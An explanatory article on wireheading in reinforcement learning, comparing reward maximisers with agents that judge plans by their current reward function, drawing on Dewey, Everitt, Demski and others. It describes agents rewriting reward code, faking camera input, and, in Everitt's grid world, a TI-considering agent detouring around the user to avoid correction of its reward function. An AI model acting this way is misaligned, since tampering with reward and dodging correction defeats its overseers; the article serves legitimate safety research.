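# Does putting the reward function inside an AI agent prevent wireheading, or move the tampering to its sensors?

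## Rewards, sensors and wireheading

Wireheading, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where designers express a task as a number, the reward, and build a system that tries to maximize it. Because the system evaluates actions only by this number, it has an incentive to take any action that it predicts will raise the reward, even one that doesn't advance the task. Since the 2000s, theorists have proposed several designs that would remove this incentive. Much of the debate about them concerns whether the rule that computes reward should be outside the agent, which then receives a stream of scores, or inside the agent, which then uses the rule to judge its own plans.

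### From the world to a number

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to get a high score. An action is what the agent outputs at one step, such as a motor command or a move in a game. The state is the condition of the world at that step, and how much of the world it includes depends on the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the positions of dirt and obstacles in the house as the state for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the state of the entire universe, as physicists understand it, for an agent acting in the world at large.

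Agents seldom have access to the whole state. Sensors turn part of it into an observation, such as a camera image. The agent uses its observations and past actions to form a belief about the state, often a probability for each possible state. Observation and belief can differ. If a cleaning robot saw dirt under the sofa a minute ago and has since turned away, its current image shows no dirt, but it may still assign a high probability to dirt under the sofa.

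The reward function is a rule that turns some input into a score, typically a computer program on a nearby machine. The reward signal is the number that reaches the agent, and someone can change it without changing the rule. Many papers also use the term "utility function", almost interchangeably with "reward function", for the same kind of rule when it expresses what the agent itself aims at.

In its fullest form, the path from the world to the reward runs as follows:

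state of the world → sensor → observation → belief → reward function → reward signal

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe the path from state to reward as a chain of mappings. An observation function *O* maps the state *s* to an observation *o*. An update rule *B* maps the history of actions and observations to a belief *b*, and a reward function *R* maps that belief to a reward *r* = *R*(*b*). At each stage, either the mapping or its output can go wrong.

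Real systems often leave out a step between the state and the reward. Many mathematical models let the reward function read the state directly, so that *r* = *R*(*s*), which assumes that the function has perfect access to the state. Majha and colleagues object that outside the models a reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that observations can be corrupted. In other systems the reward function scores the latest observation, *r* = *R*(*o*), and the agent uses its beliefs only to decide what to do. The designer chooses what the reward function reads, and that choice strongly affects which steps between state and reward an agent has reason to tamper with.

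Everitt and colleagues separate the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to complete the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. When the process that delivers the reward works as planned, a high observed reward is fairly good evidence of a high intended reward, but this is no longer true once the agent wireheads.

### Tampering with the reward and gaming the rule

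The term "wireheading" traces back to experiments on rats. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that a current through an electrode in the brain could act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the discovery began when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received its last shock. The novelist Larry Niven later wrote of "wireheads", people addicted to such a current, and writers on artificial intelligence borrowed the term for machines that supply their own reward.

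Agents can also collect undeserved reward without tampering with any part of the path from sensors to reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not its purpose. King Midas, for example, got the golden touch he asked for, but it also turned his food to gold. The standard machine learning example is a boat-racing program that circled one spot on the course, collecting the same incidental reward repeatedly instead of heading for the finish. The game counted the points correctly, but its scoring rule rewarded the wrong behaviour.

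Everitt and colleagues describe a different case in another video game, Super Mario. A bug in some versions lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set the score directly. The score would then no longer reflect anything that happened in the game, and a better scoring rule would not help, since the agent could overwrite its output just as easily.

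*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the remedy for exploitation of a poor rule is more careful specification, whereas wireheading calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. A comment in the online discussion of *Specification gaming* adds that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would have to be implemented somewhere, and the agent might tamper with that implementation.

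The term "wireheading" has a narrow and a broad sense. *clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses it only for direct interference with the reward signal, and lists tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs separately. The broad sense, common in the theoretical papers, covers all three. Its two main forms are reward-function tampering, which changes the function's code or output, and sensor tampering, which changes the relation between the world and the observations the function receives. Everitt and his co-authors call sensor tampering "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function.

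Sensor tampering is close to gaming, and Everitt and colleagues class it as a special kind of gaming because the reward function stays intact but receives false input. If a robot props a photograph in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of the lens, so in one sense the sensor hasn't changed. Under their definition, an agent therefore tampers when it changes how task-relevant features of the world appear in the observation beyond the range its designers intended. Propping up the photograph counts as tampering, while turning the camera to look elsewhere is within the intended range. Because this distinction depends on what the designers intended, nobody could find it by inspecting the hardware alone.

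### Why every link is within reach

Reinforcement learning is usually described with a firm boundary between agent and environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards. By convention, the computation of reward belongs to the environment even when it happens inside the robot's casing, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a sensible way to set up a mathematical problem, but it is an assumption that may not hold in a physical system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that even something as abstract as the score in a board game "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that physical object.

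Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to contrast "dualistic" agents with embedded ones. Alexei, the dualistic agent, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and no sequence of button presses changes his brain. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and modify itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

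The parts that produce an embedded agent's reward belong to its environment, so its actions may be able to change them. A robot with an arm can cover its camera lens. It may also be able to replace the data travelling from the camera to the processor, as in the delusion box, a device imagined by the theorists Ring and Orseau that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. If the agent can write to the memory that holds its beliefs, it can store whichever belief produces the most reward. With the same access, it can change the reward function's code or the register that holds the computed reward. Majha and colleagues count six points of attack. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that sensor tampering does not strictly require embeddedness, because an agent outside the environment can also exploit a reward rule that depends on only part of the state. Changing the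 reward function or signal does require that the agent's actions can reach it.

An agent may be able to alter a link without having a reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event when it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. Such a goal can exist only for things on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, so an analyst can rule out an incentive to alter something by showing that no such path runs through it. However, a path does not guarantee an incentive. An agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by rewriting it. Much of the work on wireheading involves redesigning what the agent maximises so that a link it could physically alter no longer lies on any path to a higher score.

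Theorists often start such redesigns from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. It considers every program consistent with its experience so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then looks ahead to a fixed horizon, alternating between the replies each program might give and its own best next move, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, rₖ + … + rₘ. No computer could run this procedure. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their model of a dualistic agent, since it stands outside its environment and cannot represent a change to itself. AIXI has no reward function of its own. It receives rewards from outside together with its observations,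 and the observations matter only for predicting further rewards.

An agent of this kind running on real hardware would treat its own reward channel as part of the environment program, and in some of the futures it considered, it would have taken control of that channel. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) builds this situation into a small grid world. When the agent steps on a particular tile, every later reward is replaced with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than any amount of ordinary play could earn. Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that maximises reward.

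*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes, and finds that no observation can settle whether the reward is only a message about something else. Suppose the agent's designers send a large reward to indicate that they like the state of the world. The agent could hypothesise that the state of the world pleased them or that sending the reward did, and both hypotheses predict every reward it has received.

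### A robot, a box and a camera

In a hypothetical example for comparing designs, a robot's designers want it to put diamonds in a box. A camera watches the box, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera image and delivers the count as the reward signal. This rule is reasonable because the count in the image equals the count in the box as long as the camera shows the box accurately.

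The robot can carry out any of three plans and correctly predicts the results of each. Under WORK, it fetches three diamonds and puts them in the box. Under REWRITE, it leaves the box empty and edits the reward function to return 100 whatever the image contains. Under FAKE, it leaves the box empty and tapes a picture of ten diamonds over the lens.

| Plan | Diamonds in the box | Diamonds on camera | Reward signal |
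|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| REWRITE | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| FAKE | 0 | 10 | 10 |

From left to right, the columns follow the path from the world to the number. In the WORK row they all agree, which is why counting diamonds on camera seemed a sound way to state the task. REWRITE is reward-function tampering, where the signal no longer matches the image. FAKE is sensor tampering, where the mismatch occurs one step earlier, between the box and the image. Everything after that works as designed, so the unedited function receives an image of ten diamonds and reports ten. Everitt and colleagues use a similar set-up, a grid world in which an agent moves diamonds to a goal area and can also add fake diamonds to its own view, like little pictures taped to part of a camera lens.

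The designers could try to protect the program and the camera with isolation or encryption, but Everitt and his co-authors do not expect these measures to keep pace with ever more capable agents, which may find ways around most defences. Alternatively, the designers could put the reward function inside the robot, which would then compare the three plans by applying the function to the futures it imagines, rather than by predicting the signal each plan will bring. But the function would still read camera images, so this change may only move the tampering to the sensors.

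## Evaluating plans with the agent's own reward function

The proposal to move the reward function inside the agent came from dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning as a way to state goals. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Such an agent compares possible futures only by the rewards they contain. It will do what people want as long as that is the best available way to get reward. Dewey doesn't expect this to hold for agents with human or greater intelligence, which could find more direct ways to get reward.

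Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility agent, applies its own utility function to each future it considers, instead of predicting how much reward it will receive there. The utility function is fixed in the basic design, but Dewey also describes a version that learns it.

### Two objectives

A reward maximiser and an observation-utility agent can plan in the same way almost to the end. Let *h*₀ be the agent's history so far, meaning all its past actions and observations, and let *k* be the current step. The agent considers a plan *p*, which is a rule for choosing its actions from step *k* to some final step *m*. Many complete histories *h* might result, and the agent estimates the probability of each one, written P(*h* | *h*₀, *p*). It gives every complete history a score, multiplies the score by the probability, and adds up the results. It then adopts the plan with the highest total.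 The two designs differ only in the score:

Reward maximiser: choose *p* to maximise Σₕ P(*h* | *h*₀, *p*) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

Observation-utility agent: choose *p* to maximise Σₕ P(*h* | *h*₀, *p*) · U(*h*)

Σₕ is a sum over all complete histories *h*, and rᵢ is the reward signal that reaches the agent at step *i* of *h*. The utility function U assigns a number to each complete history. In Dewey's formulas, the agent chooses one action at a time instead of a whole plan, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

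A score weighted by probability in this way is an expected value. Lecture slides in *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) illustrate the idea with a robot that looks for pets. To the robot's owner, a turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One action gives a 60% chance of a turtle and a 40% chance of a spider, so its expected utility is 2. Another gives an 80% chance of a cat, a 15% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of a spider, so its expected utility is 3.5. The robot chooses the second action, although a turtle would be the best single result.

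In the reward maximiser's formula, the rewards rₖ to rₘ are events in the history. The agent predicts them, and a plan can change them. U is not an event in any history, and the agent uses the same U for every plan and every possible result. A plan may change the code that will compute utility next week, but that change is another event in *h*, and the agent scores it with its current U.

### Scoring WORK and REWRITE

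For example, suppose the diamond-collecting robot receives a single reward at the end of its task, and let U(*h*) be the number of diamonds in the last camera image of the history. The robot predicts the result of each plan correctly, so each sum has only one term.

As a reward maximiser, the robot expects a reward signal of 3 from WORK and 100 from REWRITE, so it edits its reward function.

As an observation-utility agent, the robot makes the same predictions, including that the edited function would return 100. It then applies its current, unedited function to the predicted camera image from each future. The image after WORK shows three diamonds and scores 3. The image after REWRITE shows an empty box and scores 0, so the robot fetches the diamonds.

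| Plan | Predicted image | Reward maximiser's score | Observation-utility agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | three diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| REWRITE | empty box | 100 | 0 |

The observation-utility agent has the same physical ability to edit the function and knows just as much about it, but it gains nothing by its own standard from doing so. It can still gain from the FAKE plan, because that plan changes the image that U takes as input.

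The difference becomes clearer if the edit might fail. Let *q* be the probability that it succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the box empty and the reward at 0. The reward maximiser then expects 100*q* from REWRITE, so it prefers REWRITE to WORK whenever *q* is above 3%. If better security lowered *q* to 2%, the robot would go back to work until it realised that it could write 1,000 instead of 100, which would raise the expected reward from 2 to 20. The observation-utility agent scores REWRITE at 0 regardless of *q* or the size of the number.

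Designers who keep the reward maximiser could penalise it for tampering, or make it falsely believe that tampering is impossible. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, considers such patches the wrong approach, because the agent would still have an incentive to get around them, whereas changing its objective makes them unnecessary. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds that a suitable penalty may be hard to write, because it would have to spare useful self-modifications, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations without much affecting its behaviour, and penalise all others.

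### What "inside" means

The physical location of the reward function does not affect the agent's incentive to tamper with it. Suppose the designers seal the counting program in a box and bolt the box into the robot's chest. If the robot still predicts which number the box will output and chooses the plan with the highest predicted number, it is a reward maximiser and has the same reason as before to open the box.

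Demski's remedy keeps the same box but connects it differently. While planning, the robot passes each imagined future to the box, which returns a score for that future. The box could even be in another building, provided the robot used it this way, because the timing of the scoring matters rather than the box's location. A reward maximiser tries to maximise the output the box will give after the plan has been carried out, whatever program the box contains by then. An observation-utility agent instead uses the score it gets before the plan begins, so the plan cannot influence that score.

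Demski compares this with philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Similarly, a reward maximiser pursues a high value of "whatever function is in the utility module", so replacing the function is a way to succeed. An observation-utility agent uses the function that is currently in the module. It aims for a high count of diamonds in the image, and it judges every future it considers by that aim, even those in which the module contains something else.

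The comparison helps explain why such a small change in the formula has such a large effect. Both robots may have the same line of code for counting diamonds, but the line defines one robot's goal, while for the other it is a part of the world that happens to control how much reward it receives.

Demski calls the problem that observation-utility agents solve "the easy problem of wireheading". It is easy because the designers are assumed to already have a function they are willing to build into the agent. The hard problem arises when they don't, for example because they want the agent to satisfy a person but cannot write down what would satisfy that person. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that wireheading disappears once the agent is an observation-utility agent, but that somebody still has to specify the utility function U.

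Demski and Garrabrant also note that some researchers count observation-utility agents as a kind of reinforcement learning. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" for any agent that optimises a reward signal, and call the observation-utility method "current-RF optimization". A more general name is current-function evaluation, since the agent judges all imagined futures with the function it has now. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier works, including Dewey's and a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

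### The Gödel machine and Hay's optimal agents

The rule that an agent should judge a change of goal by the goal it already has is older than Dewey's paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides about rewrites. The program starts with some ordinary method for acting in the world and a proof searcher, which looks for formal proofs about the machine's own hardware, software and surroundings. For a candidate replacement program, the searcher has to prove a statement of this form:

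u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and continue the search)

Here u is the utility function in the machine's current axioms, and it appears on both sides. The machine switches only after it finds a proof. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine may replace that too, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

Suppose u counts diamonds and the new program would contain a function that always returns 100. After the switch, the machine would have no reason to fetch diamonds, so the expected count would fall and the inequality would be false. A machine whose axioms are true could therefore never prove the inequality. The need for proof also makes the Gödel machine conservative, because it has to pass over any improvement, however large, whose benefit it can't prove.

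This rule protects any u, and Schmidhuber's typical u is the expected sum of future reward inputs. In one of his examples, an axiom adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever a certain pair of bits reads 11, on the assumption that only inputs from outside can change those bits. A machine with this axiom would have no reason to change the axiom, but it would have a reason to make its surroundings send 11 as often as possible. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the best policy in some "uninteresting" environments is to repeat a single action that activates a pleasure centre, as fast as possible and forever. A Gödel machine there may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. So a Gödel machine has Dewey's protection for the utility function, but in its typical form it is still a reward maximiser.

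Hay's slides define a utility function over a variable in the world that people care about, such as the temperature of a room over time, rather than over reward. For a thermostat with target temperature γ, the function is −Σ(tᵢ − γ)², so each departure from the target lowers utility by the square of its size. The agent must also predict the inputs that will follow its actions and infer the variable's value from its complete history. In the thermostat example, Hay makes this inference trivial by assuming that the thermometer always reads correctly.

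Reinforcement learning is a special case of this framework, in which the variable is the sequence of reward signals and the utility function is their sum. The agent doesn't need to infer the variable, because the rewards are already in its history. Hay grants that this makes the special case simpler, but argues that people don't want an agent that receives as much reward as possible. Maximising reward produces what they do want only if something in the environment, such as a person who controls the rewards, makes the reward depend reliably on it. If that dependence is imperfect, the agent will not in general achieve what they want. Hay remarks that people think of reinforcement as similar to teaching a child, when it is more like controlling a drug addict's supply.

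Dewey's paper cites a 2007 version of Hay's *Optimal Agents*. Hay's utility function scores effects in the world, whereas Dewey's scores histories, but Hay's is easy to convert into Dewey's. If *e* is a possible effect and P(*e* | *h*) is its probability given a complete history *h*, then U(*h*) = Σₑ U(*e*) · P(*e* | *h*) gives every history a score. A function over histories can therefore express a goal about the world, as far as the agent's history contains evidence about it.

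### The dispute of 2011

Dewey's paper drew objections in the spring of 2011, while it was still a draft, on LessWrong and on Usenet, an older discussion network. Several critics held that an observation-utility agent would wirehead just like a reward maximiser. Tyler (2011) warmly recommended the paper in *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread named after it, and Curt Welch disagreed. Welch argued that any real machine needs hardware to calculate the expected value of each option. The machine can therefore be treated as two machines, one that calculates values and one that picks actions to maximise the output of the calculation, whether the calculating hardware is called part of the agent or part of the environment. In his view, a sufficiently intelligent agent will discover that it can modify that hardware, so wireheading is always possible.

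Welch was right that the function has to sit in hardware, which the agent may be able to change, and that relabelling a component changes nothing, as the box in the robot's chest illustrates. The weak step in Welch's argument is the phrase about maximising the output of the calculation. This can mean choosing the option that the current calculation scores highest, or acting so that the calculating hardware will later produce high numbers. Only an agent that does the second has a reason to modify the hardware, and Dewey's agent does the first.

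Dewey answered along these lines on LessWrong. A reward maximiser tries to maximise the reward it will be given in the future, whereas an observation-utility agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. Dewey asked Welch's side how changing that function would lead to a world that scores highly under the current one. In general it wouldn't, though Dewey allowed an exception for a utility function that directly values self-alteration.

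Five years later, Everitt, Filan and colleagues put the disagreement into mathematical form. In their model, every action includes a choice of the next step's utility function, so the agent can always rewrite its goal without penalty. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. They define a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Welch's two-part machine is an agent of this kind, if read the way his conclusion requires. The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that always returns 1, because its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10. The agent rewrites its utility function even though that function is as much a part of it as Dewey's is of his agent.

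"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes a "realistic" agent that scores the whole future with its present function and takes into account that a rewritten successor would act on a different one. The paper proves that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every version of itself that it actually turns into will also choose optimally by the original function. If a change would make its successor behave worse in some situation that might arise, the change lowers the expected score today, so the agent doesn't make it. The paper calls the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". The proof assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do and that they do not affect its beliefs about the environment. Under those assumptions, it supports Dewey against Welch.

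The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that any observation-utility agent is also a reward maximiser. He defined a reward that is 0 at every step before the last and U(*h*) at the last step. The rewards then sum to U(*h*), so whatever Dewey had shown about reward maximisers should apply to the agent too. Dewey replied that an agent receives its reward from its environment, and that nobody can make a received signal equal U(*h*) just by defining it that way.

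The diamond robot shows why this reply works. Under WORK, the delivered signal and U(*h*) are both 3, and Hibbard's construction seems harmless. Under REWRITE, U(*h*) is 0 but the delivered signal is 100. If the reward is defined as U(*h*), it is different from the signal, and the robot has no reason to tamper with the signal. If the reward is the signal that a physical device delivers, it no longer equals U(*h*) once the robot has edited the device. The dispute was about what happens when tampering with the reward is possible, and in that case the two agents behave differently.

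Hibbard had proposed that an AI should value people's long-term life satisfaction, which it would learn to recognise. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that such an AI would increase its reinforcement by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He cited Dewey's criticism of reinforcement learning and called his own error a specific example of the general problem that Hutter and Dewey had described.

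Tyler was less sure than Welch that all such systems wirehead, and saw some advantage in Dewey's design. If the component that evaluates behaviour is part of the agent, the designers can build in the goal directly, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to work out the goal from a stream of rewards. But Tyler thought that with suitable rewards, and artificial memories from before its "birth", a reinforcement learner could be trained to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to specified inputs. On LessWrong, he took this to undermine the claim that the two kinds of agent behave differently. The argument doesn't show this, because such training determines only what an agent does in the specified situations, and the dispute was about an agent that discovers an option nobody had specified. A reward maximiser that discovers REWRITE still evaluates it by the reward it expects.

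Tyler also pointed to a passage in Dewey's draft that shows a limit on what the design can guarantee. Dewey wrote that observation-utility agents have no characteristic behaviour, because any agent can be written as one by choosing a U that gives a high score to exactly those histories in which the agent acts as it actually does. For a reward maximiser, U(*h*) = rₖ + … + rₘ is enough. An agent with this utility function has no reason to replace it, but still has reason to take control of the reward signal.

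Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the last reward it received. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The hedonistic agent uses the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would no longer care about winning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add in a footnote that their theorem doesn't cover whether the agent would alter the chess program to give high rewards for games it isn't winning. Evaluating plans with its current utility function keeps the agent from rewriting that function, but the function here depends on the reward signal, and the agent can still tamper with the program that sends it.

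## When the agent protects, changes or ignores its own reward function

Current-function evaluation removes an agent's reason to replace its reward function with one that is easier to satisfy. But the designers may also change the function to correct a mistake, or a fault may damage it. An agent with no reason to rewrite its own function may still have a reason to stop its designers from doing so, depending on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

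### Two objectives for a function that can change

Everitt and colleagues analyse this in a model published in 2019 and revised in 2021. At each time *t*, the world is in a state Sₜ, and a parameter Θₜ describes the reward function that the agent's machinery implements. The reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Between steps, a user can correct the parameter or the agent's actions can alter it. The agent and the reward function both have access to the whole state, so the model doesn't include sensors.

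At step *k*, with *m* as the last step, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected values of these sums:

Reward maximiser: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ), or Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Current-function evaluation: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ), or Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Only the subscript on Θ differs. A reward maximiser can raise its total by changing the later reward functions, Θₖ₊₁ to Θₘ, but Θₖ is already set when the agent chooses its action.

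Everitt and colleagues draw both cases as causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An analyst looks for paths of arrows from a decision to a reward. The reward maximiser's diagram has two such paths from the first action. One goes through the next state and is the way the designers want the agent to earn reward. The other goes through Θ₂ and is reward-function tampering. Current-function evaluation removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the reward.

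A longer path can remain, because Θ₂ also affects what the agent does next. This path runs from the first action to Θ₂, then to the second action, the third state and the reward. An agent whose reward function counts diamonds today will end up with fewer of them if the function counts rocks tomorrow. Economists and decision theorists call a plan time-inconsistent if the agent will later abandon it in this way. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by how they deal with this problem. A "TI-considering" agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever function is in force by then. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions, even if it won't. The longer path exists only for the TI-considering agent.

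The guarantee therefore depends on the type of agent. Under assumptions discussed below, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. Two tiles hold the reward parameters, and at each step the agent receives

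Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its tile. The initial values mistakenly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. Another tile represents the user. When the agent passes it, the user sets the parameters to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

A standard reward maximiser gets the most reward by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the initial and intended reward functions both give a reward of 0 per step, but the altered function gives 2.

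Neither agent that uses current-function evaluation gains anything by flipping a parameter, because each scores the future with its current reward function, in which a diamond counts −1. They differ in how they treat the user. Suppose the agent can take a short route past the user, which leaves ten steps in which an object can lie in the goal area, or a detour, which leaves eight. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it meets the user, it will deliver a diamond, which is worth −10 by its current function. If it takes the detour, it will deliver a rock, worth +8. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

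The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will deliver a rock by either route, earning +10 by the short one and +8 by the detour. It takes the short route, the user corrects its reward function, and it delivers a diamond instead. The designers get what they wanted because the agent's forecast was wrong. However, the agent does not seek correction, and if the user were not on its route, it would go on collecting rocks.

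To plan like this, an agent must be able to query its reward function for scores, as Demski's robot queries its box. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this "query access" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They tested an agent with query access in a variant of the grid world based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the agent can push around the words that state the rules. The initial rule correctly rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks, so an agent could get more reward by pushing the word "reward" to make rocks rewarding and then collecting them. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, but the agent with current-function evaluation did not. The standard agent received more reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

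The second agent in that experiment learned separate forecasts for rocks and diamonds and pursued whichever the current rule named. If it accidentally pushed the word, it could switch to rocks, so unlike a TI-considering agent, it did not defend its goal.

### When the assumptions fail

Both versions of the guarantee assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That assumption fails if others can read the function. Suppose a trading partner inspects a robot's code and supplies diamonds only to robots that value the partner's welfare. A robot whose reward function counts diamonds may then get more of them by switching to a function that values the partner's welfare, so even its old function may favor the switch. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of case, in which an agent changes its function to convince others that it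 will cooperate.

The function must also be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world regardless of which reward function the agent currently holds. A function that awards a bonus for its own replacement breaks this assumption and gives the agent a direct reason to replace it. Dewey allowed this exception in 2011 for a utility function that values self-alteration.

For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also be uninformative about how the world works. Suppose the user knows where the diamonds are, and their reaction to a tampered function would reveal the location. The agent might then tamper to observe the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to tamper, provided it also assumes that it will not observe its later reward functions.

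Everitt and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that some working reward function always exists, although damage to a physical machine could leave the program unable to return any score. They accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions about privacy, state and information, but argue that stating these assumptions lets designers judge case by case how much the violations matter.

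Even when every assumption holds, an agent that pursues only its current objective may make a later one impossible to achieve. In the grid world, the agent can push objects but not pull them. While collecting rocks, it could push the diamond into a corner, and it would then be unable to get the diamond out if the user later corrected its objective.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on what the designers fear more. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to program because it can compare whole plans directly. The TI-considering agent has to work backwards from its last decision, finding what it would do at each step under every reward function it might have by then.

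Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen action with another. Some common algorithms ignored the replacements completely, while others learned to avoid those that lowered their reward. From this work and earlier research on interruption, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA naturally TI-considering. Q-learning values an action as if the best available action will follow it, whereas SARSA uses the action that actually follows.

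### Proofs that an agent keeps its goal

The TI-considering agent's behaviour fits an informal argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) that almost any capable agent will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. Hibbard proved a version of this as Proposition 4 in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012).

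In Hibbard's setting, an agent follows a policy π that takes the history so far, *h*, and returns both an action *a*′ and the policy π′ to use from then on. The agent can therefore replace itself at every step. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of what follows:

v(π, *h*) = u(*h*) + γ · v(π′, *ha*′)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *ha*′ is the history extended by the new action. The agent starts with a policy π\* that always picks the action and successor with the highest value. By Proposition 4, π\* always picks itself as its successor if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

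The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, π\* switches to a different policy π′. Because π\* switches only for a strict improvement, π′ must be worth more than π\* would be after the same action. These values are averages over the possible next observations, so π′ must still be worth more after at least one of them. Call the history at that point *h*′. Both values at *h*′ contain the same utility u(*h*′) and the same factor γ, which cancel, so the action and successor chosen by π′ at *h*′ must be worth more than those chosen by π\*. This contradicts the definition of π\*, which chooses the most valuable action and successor at every history.

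The conditions matter for the same reasons as the assumptions in the grid world. If the environment could read the agent's program, as the trading partner reads the robot's code, the same action might have different results depending on which policy the agent was running. If the discounting changed over time, the agent might later reject the choice it now considers best, so it would have a reason to restrict its future choices.

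Hibbard notes that the proposition does not depend on how the agent computes utility. It applies to an agent that scores camera images as well as to one that scores a model of the world, so it does not rule out sensor tampering. It also covers only the agent's own choices, and Hibbard observes that an agent may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting its implementation.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues found the condition about strict improvement too convenient. Hibbard had used it to show only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, and an agent that broke ties differently might choose another policy. Everitt and Filan's group proved a theorem about the realistic agent that covers every optimal policy. It still allows the agent to turn into a successor that would act badly in a situation that the agent's own choices prevent.

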